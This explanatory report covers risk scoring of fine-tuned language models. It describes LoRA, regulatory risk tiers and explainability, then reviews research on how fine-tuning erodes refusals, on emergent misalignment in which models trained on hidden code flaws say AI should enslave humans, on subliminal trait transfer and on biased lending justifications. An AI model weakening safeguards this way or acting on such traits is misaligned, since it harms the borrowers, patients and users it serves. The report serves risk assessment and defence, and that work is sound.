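# Risk scoring of fine-tuned AI models and the case for requiring explainability in high-risk uses

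## What do fine-tuning, risk tiers and explainability mean?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task, a field or a style. A bank, a hospital or an employer can use it to turn a general chat model into a tool for its own work without building a model from scratch. Some of that work seriously harms people when it goes wrong, for instance when a bank wrongly refuses a loan or a doctor acts on a wrong diagnosis. Bank supervisors and some governments therefore ask organisations to judge the danger in advance. Organisations may use a risk score, a number that summarises how likely a model is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. The score places the model or its use in a risk tier, a class that carries a fixed set of obligations.

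One possible obligation is explainability, which means that someone must be able to tell a person why the model gave a particular output. People disagree about whether this should be a condition of use wherever errors do serious harm, partly because the language models that organisations now fine-tune are among the hardest to explain.

### How a language model is made

A language model produces text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

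The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Next, in instruction and safety training, the developer trains the base model on sample answers, then rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. This turns it into a chat model that follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests.

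Fine-tuning by a later user comes last. An organisation takes a finished chat model as its starting model and trains it again on examples of its own. (Instruction and safety training relies on similar techniques, and engineers often call that fine-tuning as well.)

A different organisation usually carries out this last stage, mainly because of cost. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Financial firms generally lack the money and computing power to develop their own large language models, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues note in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from an institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Fine-tuning costs far less. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned chat models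 of one to eight billion weights, testing 80 combinations of model, dataset and settings with only a single graphics processor in the cloud.

Some developers release a model's weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights and offer fine-tuning through an application programming interface (API). The customer sends in training data, the developer's computers do the training, and the customer can then use the customised model without having its weights. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers some means of fine-tuning or had announced plans to.

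Either way, nobody has a full view of the finished model. The developer doesn't know the borrowers, patients or job applicants it will later be used on, and the later user knows little about its original training. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it relied on other companies' models. The developer's safety tests don't establish how safe the finished model is, since further training can weaken a model's safeguards or, in some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, improve them.

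### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which eight Microsoft researchers, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), introduced in *LoRA*. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices, by which each layer multiplies its input. LoRA leaves such a matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

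W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person running the training chooses r, called the rank, and keeps it small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning would adjust all 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, LoRA trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the starting model. Training changes only A and B. Engineers usually multiply BA by a fixed constant divided by r, so that they don't have to retune everything else when they change the rank. After training, they can add BA to W, and the merged model is no larger or slower than the original. Anyone who has kept A and B can subtract the product to recover W.

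Hu and colleagues guessed that this small addition would be enough because the change a model needs for a new task has a simple structure, even though the model itself does not. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, where the full rank was 12,288. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions would take up 354 gigabytes, including the original model, instead of 35 terabytes. *BaLoRA* (2026), which proposes a newer variant, still starts from the same equation.

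These savings let an organisation keep dozens of adapted models for almost nothing, and each may behave differently and need its own risk assessment. The small number of trained values is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that can alter every entry of W. LoRA restricts the pattern of these changes, but they can still be large.

### Risk of the use and risk of the model

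The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as quoted by the legal news site JD Supra, defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. For a fine-tuned model, it helps to separate the risk of the model, which is how likely it is to go wrong, from the risk of the use, which is how much harm a wrong decision would do and to whom.

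A bank could use the same model to sort its internal mail and to recommend who gets a mortgage. Even if the model erred equally often in both jobs, wrongly refusing a mortgage would do far more harm than misrouting a letter. A scorecard of six well-tested questions may seldom err, but its errors are still serious if it decides who gets a mortgage.

US bank supervisors make much the same distinction in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies in April. They say a model's inherent risk reflects its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Its materiality depends on how much of the bank's business relies on its output (exposure) and what the bank uses it for (purpose). The supervisors add that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Their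 definition of model risk covers adverse financial consequences, which is narrower than harm to the people a decision affects. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which includes fine-tuned chat models, because the supervisors consider it too new and fast-changing.

Fine-tuning and use affect these risks separately. When a bank retrains a chat model on loan files, it changes the model's weights and therefore how likely the model is to make an error. Using the model on loan applications changes how serious an error would be, even if the bank hasn't changed the weights.

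### How a tier turns a rating into obligations

A score by itself obliges nobody to do anything. The obligations come with the tier. Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has written this link into its rules for models. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, defines a model risk rating as a tier that reflects both the model's own vulnerabilities and the materiality of its impact. The tier then determines:

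- how often and how deeply reviewers examine the model
- how much documentation the institution must keep
- how senior a person must approve the model
- how closely the institution monitors it, and how soon it rates the model again.

The tier, together with the reviewers' findings, can also lead to limits on how the institution may use the model. OSFI wants institutions to rate a model's risk without counting any controls, and to revisit the rating after a trigger such as a fall in performance or a material change in the model's use or data. Fine-tuning on new files seems to be such a trigger.

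Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they automate administrative decisions. It contains 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. A project's share of those points places it in one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, and a project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has 15% taken off its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which moves it to Level II. The level determines, among other things, the type of peer review the project needs and how much a human must be involved in the decision.

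Questions about the algorithm account for at most 15 of the 169 points, compared with 52 for the impact of the decision and 55 for the data. The tier therefore depends much more on the use than on the model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also instructs departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A system therefore gets a lower rating when the department knows less about it, which is odd for a model that another organisation trained.

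### Explainability and interpretability

Official bodies do not agree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output, such as a refused credit application, and "interpretability" for how the model works inside. They point out that NIST reverses the two terms. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that NIST is now revising, "explainability" refers to how and "interpretability" to why. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge in a technical specification that the field's terminology is inconsistent, and they use "explainability" for both.

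| | Why did the model give this output? | How does the model work inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Explainability | Interpretability |
| NIST | Interpretability | Explainability |
| ISO/IEC | Explainability | Explainability |

The disagreement has practical effects when a rule uses one of the words. A bank told to use an "explainable" model might prepare reasons for each refused customer or an account of how the model works, and either could satisfy one reader of the rule but not another. In the BIS paper, explainability is the extent to which someone can tell a person why a model gave a particular output, and interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings. This usage suits decisions about people best because it has a separate term for explaining the output, which is what an applicant would ask about. Both are matters of degree,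 so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept "yes, to a certain extent" as an answer.

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow directly. For example, a short decision tree for loans might check whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, and then whether their debts exceed a third of their income. The path through those checks explains the decision. Publishing a model's weights does not make it interpretable in this way. ISO/IEC observe that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, and an open chat model can have billions.

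Opaque models are usually given post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. SHAP and LIME, for example, estimate which inputs most affected the output. Unlike the path through a decision tree, a post hoc explanation can be wrong about how the model produced its output. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

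Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. For example, a bank may know that missed payments are the most important factor across all its applicants, but this does not tell an applicant who has never missed a payment why the bank turned her down.

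### An invented example: the bank's loan model

Suppose a bank downloads an open chat model with 8 billion weights to help with consumer loans, and fine-tunes it on 20,000 past loan files. Each file holds an application, the loan officer's decision and the officer's reasons. At 500 tokens per file, the training data comes to 10 million tokens. The bank uses LoRA at rank 16 on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. This means training 131,072 numbers for each of the 64 matrices, or about 8.4 million in total, equal to roughly 0.1% of the model's weights. For every new application, the fine-tuned model recommends approval or refusal and drafts the reasons.

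The risk of this use is high because a wrong refusal can leave someone without a car or a home, and a wrong approval can put a borrower in debt he cannot repay. The risk of the model is harder to state because its developer tested it as a general chat model, before the bank fine-tuned it. The bank's fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce loan officers' past decisions, including their mistakes.

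The reasons the model drafts may not be what led to its recommendation. ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies what affected a decision, from a justification, which is information that would be sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not it played any part. Suppose the model drafts the sentence "Your debts are too high for your income". That may be true of the applicant and a good enough ground for refusal, even if the recommendation was actually based on her postcode. Training on officers' written reasons will make the model good at producing such sentences, but it includes no check on whether they are rationales.

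Under most supervisors' guidelines, a model that is both opaque and important to the business will probably get a high rating, which brings stricter requirements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find some irony in this, since explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. The bank's loan model is one of these, so the bank and its supervisors have to decide how to rate it and whether the bank must be able to explain it.

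## How does fine-tuning change a model's risks?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that a little fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of two chat models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten harmful examples were enough, according to a Stanford HAI brief on the work, and fine-tuning on popular datasets with no harmful content also weakened the safeguards somewhat.

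The finding about harmless data matters most to a bank or a hospital, which is unlikely to train a model on harmful material on purpose but can still weaken its safeguards by accident while using fine-tuning as intended. Researchers call any change in a model's measured safety after fine-tuning, for better or worse, safety drift. They usually measure it by sending the model the same harmful requests before and after the training. The refusal rate is the share of those requests that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that it answers.

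### How far refusals fall

Fine-tuning on very little harmless data can be enough to make a model answer harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested this with 100 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers. After full fine-tuning on these examples, a Llama 3 chat model answered 75.4% of harmful requests. Two versions of the model that the researchers had aligned themselves went from answering none to answering 85.7% and 59.6%. The researchers saw the same trend with a second instruction dataset and with Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. The models' ability to answer science questions and recall news articles declined much less.

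The damage varies widely with the model and the training data. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing safety drift. To demonstrate it, they fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA, in one pass over harmless data from up to five fields. They then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. Of the 16 fine-tuned models, 15 refused harmful requests less often than the models they started from. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

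| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Training on general instructions lowered refusal rates the most, by about 35 points on average, and training on maths the least, by about 3 points. But the field of the training data is a poor predictor of the effect on a particular model. Training on code barely changed Qwen3's refusal rate but cut the smaller Llama model's from 78.1% to 13.6%. When both Llama models were trained on medical data, the smaller one's rate fell less than the larger one's. Seth and colleagues ran each combination only once, so a change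 as small as 0.3 points may be chance, and the count of 15 out of 16 makes the results look slightly more uniform than they are.

Fine-tuning on maths tends to have a mild effect on safety, but not for every model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small chat models on 100 maths problems and had another model rate their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). With LoRA, the average rating for Qwen3 1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63, which was higher than after fine-tuning on 100 random general instructions. The average for Llama 3.2 3B barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10.

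All these researchers tested fine-tuned models they had made themselves. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes as well as versions they adapted from open models. They ran general and field-specific safety tests and found large, uneven changes. A model frequently improved on one test and got worse on another, which makes it hard to give the model a single score. Khan and colleagues conclude that testing the starting model's safety is not an adequate basis for managing the risks of its fine-tuned versions.

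These results also suggest that fine-tuning does not always make models less safe. A bank that fine-tunes a chat model should expect the model's safety to change. Most of the evidence suggests the model will refuse less often, but the bank cannot know how much its safety has changed until it tests the finished model.

### Medical models

Researchers have studied medical models in particular, and their results conflict. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, based on 67 ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. The conversations typically open with an innocent question and work up to a request that the model should refuse. Two language models score every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

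Liu and colleagues tested 22 models, including two medical models called II-Medical that were fine-tuned from Qwen3 chat models. Comparing each medical model with the one it started from removes the effect of size. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. The larger model lost more but remained slightly safer than the smaller one. These two comparisons cover only one developer's fine-tuning, so they can't establish what medical training does in general.

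Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no consistent effect on safety. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient another's medication. Another language model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. Seven of the 14 medical models broke them less often than their counterparts. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.451).

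This average combines changes in both directions. The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models became less safe. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, was less safe than the original at 4 billion weights but safer at 27 billion. The starting models may also have had little room to get worse, because most of the medical families build on Llama, and the Llama models in the study already broke the principles by obeying harmful instructions in 80.7% of cases on average.

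Nakao and Takemoto's results are good evidence that medical fine-tuning need not make a model less safe. But the models differ in their training data, training methods and starting points, so the comparison does not show which difference explains UltraMedical's results. A hospital therefore cannot use it to work out how to fine-tune a model safely, and cannot assume that a model is safer because its developer trained it on medicine.

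### Languages and personal data

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less safe in one language but not in another. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, an open multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples split equally among English, Korean and Chinese. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds. They then sent the model 291 harmful requests in several languages and used an automatic classifier to flag unsafe answers. The share of answers flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean. They detected no change in English, although the model refused outright less often.

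Errors in the Korean training data do not fully explain the rise in flagged Korean answers. When Nikkumbh and colleagues left that data out and trained on English and Chinese alone, the share of flagged Korean answers still rose to about 18%. Refusals also fell in Swahili, which was in none of the training data. Three Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which answers came from the fine-tuned model, confirmed the Korean rise but put it at only 40% to 75% of the classifier's figure. Even at the lowest estimate, a company that checked its model only in English would have missed a real loss of safety for its Korean customers.

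A larger comparison suggests that this is a general problem. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* examined Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models fine-tuned on harmless data translated into nine languages. In some settings, the models complied with harmful requests four times as often as before fine-tuning. The outcome depended on both the training language and the test language, and general measures of ability did not track it. An organisation therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model that does its job well has kept its safeguards.

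The content of an organisation's own records can also affect a fine-tuned model's safety. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes experiments on open chat models of up to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 real pairs of customer support messages from a booking service, with and without customers' personal details. Before fine-tuning, the models gave strong refusals to 42.6% of harmful requests on average. Afterwards that share could fall to single digits, and the damage was worst when the data included personal details. Removing names and addresses is therefore worth doing for safety as well as privacy, but it doesn't guarantee a safe model, because refusals fell sharply across the models.

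### Why harmless training weakens refusals

One explanation is that safety training can succeed by changing little more than the first few tokens of an answer. Each token a model writes depends on those before it, and a refusal usually opens with a few stock words such as "I can't help". After those words, almost any model will complete the refusal, because such sentences normally continue that way.

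In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models token by token and found the largest differences at the start of the answer. When they made a base model begin its answers with a refusal, it became much safer without any safety training. Fine-tuning also changed the opening tokens most. This would explain why fine-tuning on harmless data makes models less safe. Nearly every answer in an ordinary instruction dataset begins by helping, so training on it makes a helpful opening more likely for every request, including harmful ones.

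If the account is right, a fine-tuned model should still recognise harmful requests but be more likely to answer them. The experiments in *DataShield* (2026) fit this prediction. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of each harmful prompt, before it began to answer, and compared it with two directions, one associated with harmfulness and the other with compliance. After harmless fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate inside the model, but the compliance score had risen. The results of *When Safety Routing Breaks* also fit, since the model's refusals collapsed while its other abilities mostly survived.

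The account explains differences between models less well. Every code dataset contains answers that begin by helping, yet in Seth and colleagues' runs one model lost 64.5 points after code training and another lost only 0.3. The account also doesn't explain on its own why Tiny Aya became less safe in Korean but hardly at all in English.

A second account looks at the weights. Springer and colleagues treat the starting model as a point θ* in a space with one dimension for each weight, and fine-tuning as a path away from it. For a small move Δθ, they estimate the loss of safety as

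loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's answers to safety-related prompts change when the weights move in each direction. Most directions hardly matter, but a few matter a great deal.

This ought to be reassuring. In a model with 8 billion weights and, say, 1,000 sensitive directions, a random move would have about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Fine-tuning for an unrelated task should almost never touch them. Springer and colleagues argue that it does because training doesn't follow a straight line. If g is the gradient, the direction in which the error on the new task rises fastest, then training sets off along −g. After a short time t the model has moved by roughly

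θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

where H describes how the gradient itself changes along the way. The first term may avoid the sensitive directions completely. The second can still point into them, and when it does, the path bends towards them. The movement in the sensitive directions then grows with t², and because the loss depends on the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. Twice as much training would do sixteen times as much damage.

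The theory predicts that a model can look stable at first and then lose its safeguards quickly, and that defences which check only the initial direction of training will fail. It applies only early in training, and only if safety depends on few directions, training initially avoids them, and the path bends towards them strongly enough. Springer and colleagues confirmed the first condition in their experiments. They did not measure the bending, which takes too much computation for models of this size, so the t⁴ law remains untested on them.

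The researchers could test a simpler score, which measured how far the finished change in the weights overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the milder ones. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that they had selected because their effect on training resembled that of harmful data. With LoRA, the method many organisations would use, the score did not clearly indicate the damage.

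Another problem with the claim that degradation is inevitable is that the theory assumes the starting model already refuses perfectly, so any change in its behaviour on safety prompts counts as a loss. The theory therefore cannot account for a model that becomes safer, as the UltraMedical models did. In Springer and colleagues' own results, harmfulness did not rise in two LoRA runs on Llama 3.2, one on maths and one on dialogue summaries.

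Nikkumbh and colleagues tested whether any weight change of a certain size would break a model's safeguards. They gave Tiny Aya two sets of random weight changes, each as large as the real fine-tuning change in every part of the model. One set raised the share of flagged Korean answers by 0.3 points and the other lowered it by 0.3 points, while the real fine-tuning raised it by 14.1 points. The drift therefore depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size. This was an exploratory test on one training run of one small model, but the result is consistent with Springer and colleagues' argument that random weight changes should be nearly harmless.

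That test doesn't decide between the two main accounts, since random changes wouldn't be expected to favour helpful openings either. Another test fits the geometric account less well. The team applied only a quarter of the real weight change, which should do a sixteenth of the damage under the formula above. That would be a rise of about 0.8 points, compared with 12.7 for the full change, but the actual rise was 4.0 points. The comparison is rough because the formula concerns the probability of good answers while the classifier counts bad ones, and because the full change may be too large for a formula meant for small changes. Both accounts may also be correct, with one describing what changes in the model's answers and the other how training causes that change.

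### Narrow training that spreads

In the cases so far, the model becomes more willing to answer harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is different, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to unrelated behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did.

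In the same work, when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code without the wider change in behavior, so the flaws alone were not responsible. One interpretation is that a model learns to imitate hidden sabotage most easily by acting like the kind of assistant that would do it, and such an assistant also behaves badly elsewhere. In 2025, Wang, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in internal features that resemble a "persona". They also found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect.

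Fine-tuning on bad advice can cause emergent misalignment, just as fine-tuning on bad code can. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect from harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, in models as small as half a billion weights. In related experiments by Springer and colleagues (2026), LoRA training on risky financial advice raised the average harmfulness of Llama 3.2's answers from 1.11 to 4.71 on a five-point scale, close to the 4.89 that openly harmful training data produced. Bad medical advice raised it to 2.46 with LoRA and to 3.65 with full fine-tuning. These experiments tested whether the models complied with harmful requests, so they show that the damage spread beyond finance and medicine, but not that the models volunteered hostile views.

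A lender or clinic may worry that its own records contain bad advice. The experiments used datasets made up of bad advice, whereas real records would contain some errors among many sound decisions. The results are a reason to check the quality of training data and to test the finished model on subjects outside its intended use, but they don't show that records from a few careless loan officers would make a model act against its users' interests.

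### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking the data may not always be enough. Organisations often use one model to write training examples for another because real records are scarce or confidential. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such examples can pass a trait from the first model to the second, even though no reader would find the trait in them.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw away anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then used the rest to fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same starting model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the teacher was a model with emergent misalignment. Its student sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions,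 even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The proposed cause is that teacher and student start with the same weights. Giving the teacher a trait slightly changes how it computes its outputs, and this change leaves slight traces in everything it writes, including numbers. Training the student to imitate those outputs shifts it in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. The explanation predicts that the effect should disappear when the two models start with different weights, and in most such pairs it did.

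The risk therefore depends on where the training data came from. If the bank in the invented example used another fine-tuned copy of its open model to write practice loan files, any fault in that copy could pass to the new model, and reading the files would not reveal it. Using a model from a different family would reduce this risk. The experiments used teacher models deliberately given strong traits, so they don't show how often this happens with ordinary synthetic data.

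### Bias, leakage, ability and purpose

An organisation needs a model to do more than refuse harmful requests, and for a loan model refusal may not be the most important requirement. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant, a small, real counterpart to the invented bank's model, on 1,035 loan decisions. The training went well by the usual measures. The quality score of the assistant's decisions rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%.

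Tests specific to lending gave a different result. After fine-tuning, the share of responses that used characteristics such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals of prompts that tried to get the model to break fair-lending rules fell from 8.3% to zero. The model was already badly biased before fine-tuning. All the percentages are also multiples of 1/24, which suggests that there may have been only 24 prompts. In that case, the model refused only two fewer prompts, but it gave biased justifications for about seven more. A bank that relied on general safety tests would not have seen that increase.

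A model trained on officers' past decisions can learn their biases even when the data doesn't include any protected characteristics. For example, the officers may have refused people from certain postcodes more often than the applicants' finances justified. Training the model to match those decisions more accurately would then make it reproduce the bias more closely.

Training data can also leak. A model sometimes memorises rare strings, such as account numbers, and repeats them when a user writes a suitable prompt. The starting model cannot leak a bank's loan files because it was never trained on them, so fine-tuning on those files creates the risk. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* links personal details in the data to more leakage and fewer refusals in the booking-support experiments. Freezing the original weights, as LoRA does, does not prevent leaks, since the added matrices can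 store information too.

Fine-tuning can affect risk by strengthening or weakening a model's abilities. A developer's earlier finding that the model was too weak to help with a dangerous task may no longer hold if the new data covers that field. Other abilities can get worse unintentionally. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a test of legal reasoning dropped from 70.9% to 59.8% after training on 100 harmful examples. Nikkumbh and colleagues' harmless instruction data made Tiny Aya slightly worse at following instructions, the skill the data was supposed to improve. In Seth and colleagues' medical case, by contrast, a Llama model trained on 8,000 consultations kept its score on medical exam questions while its refusal rate on one standard set of harmful requests fell 29.5 points from 87.0%, so its owner could not have detected the problem from an exam score.

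Fine-tuning also usually changes a model's purpose, which affects its risks. The developer of a chat model mostly tests whether it will write something harmful. Nakao and Takemoto's robot could cause harm by acting, and many of the instructions it received sounded like routine work, such as ignoring an alarm or adjusting a life-support machine. Models refused these less often than plainly destructive orders. Across all 72 models, the average violation rate was 54.4%. Models with downloadable weights, which organisations can fine-tune most freely, had a median of 72.8%, compared with 23.7% for models whose developers keep the weights private. A hospital that adapts an open model may therefore start with weak safeguards for its intended use, even before fine-tuning.

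## How can a fine-tuned model be given a risk score, and how reliable is it?

An organisation can score the training data, the change in behaviour between the starting model and the fine-tuned model, and the intended use. The invented bank would score its 20,000 loan files before training, give the chat model the same tests before and after training, and rate how much harm a wrong loan decision would do. A good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another. Faultless files don't make lending a low-risk use, and a model whose behaviour has barely changed may still be bad at judging loans.

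All these scores are proxies, because nobody can know in advance how many borrowers a model will harm. Their value depends on how closely they track that harm, and on whether two competent people scoring the same model would get the same number.

### Scoring the training data

Content filters can find openly harmful examples in a dataset, but they miss the harmless ones that weaken a model's safeguards. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose scoring each example by the direction in which it would push the model's weights.

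Their method starts from two reference directions. The researchers train one copy of the model to prefer safe answers and another to give harmful ones. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a safety direction and a danger direction. To check these directions, they moved the model's weights along each one without any further training. The model became steadily less safe along the danger direction and safer along the safety direction.

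Wang and colleagues then tracked three chat models through fine-tuning on harmless data. The weights drifted steadily in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction. In one run with Qwen3 8B, an automatic safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. A model's safeguards can apparently withstand some drift before they collapse.

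The score for a single training example z takes three steps:

1. Compute the change that one training step on z would make to each weight matrix. With LoRA, a step of size η changes the matrix by ΔW ≈ −η(B g_A + g_B A), where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the error with respect to A and B.
2. Scale that change to length one, measure how far it points in the danger direction and in the safety direction, and subtract the second figure from the first.
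3. Add up the differences over all the matrices.

As a formula:

score(z) = Σₘ ( ⟨uₘ, dₘ⟩ − ⟨uₘ, sₘ⟩ )

Here uₘ is the change to matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, all scaled to length one. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If a loan file's change to one matrix has an inner product of 0.05 with the danger direction and 0.01 with the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.04 to the file's score.

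To test the method, the researchers ranked the examples in two public instruction datasets, took five groups of 1,000 from the highest scores to the lowest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. For Qwen3 8B and the Dolly dataset, the attack success rates were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The rate fell at every step in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. For each of the five rival methods, it did so in at most one of six combinations. Scores from one model also worked for another. When the researchers used scores from the 8-billion-weight Qwen model to choose data for a 32-billion-weight one, the rate fell from 28.9% in the highest group to 2.0% in the lowest. A bank could therefore use less computing power by scoring its files on a small model before training a large one.

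The method works less well as an absolute measure of risk. When Wang and colleagues used scores from Qwen to choose data for Llama 3.1, even the lowest-scoring group produced a model that answered 28.0% of harmful requests. The results also depend on the scaling in step 2. Without it, examples with short answers scored high whether or not they did much damage, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 68.7 points to 12.5. A much simpler method, which uses a ready-made model to rate how safe a text is, separated the two extreme groups almost as well on average (43.8 points against 49.9), but it often put the groups between them in the wrong order.

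A more serious limit for a lender is that both directions come from general safety data and don't represent unfair lending. Files that teach a model to refuse people from certain postcodes could therefore get low scores. The method is useful for finding examples to remove or review, but a low score is weak evidence that the finished model will treat borrowers fairly.

### An agent that audits the finished model

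An organisation can score a change in behaviour by running a fixed set of tests on the starting and fine-tuned models and comparing the results, but these tests can miss harm that appears only in particular circumstances. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) therefore gave the task to an agent, a language model that uses software tools over many steps. They intended it for companies that offer fine-tuning through an API and want to check, before handing over a customised model, whether the customer has trained it to do harm.

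The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, with written instructions and no special training. It could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, and send the same question to both models. It could also run a standard set of 330 harmful requests, adapt those requests to what it had found in the data, and write and run code. The agent chose the order of its work and stopped when it judged that it had enough evidence.

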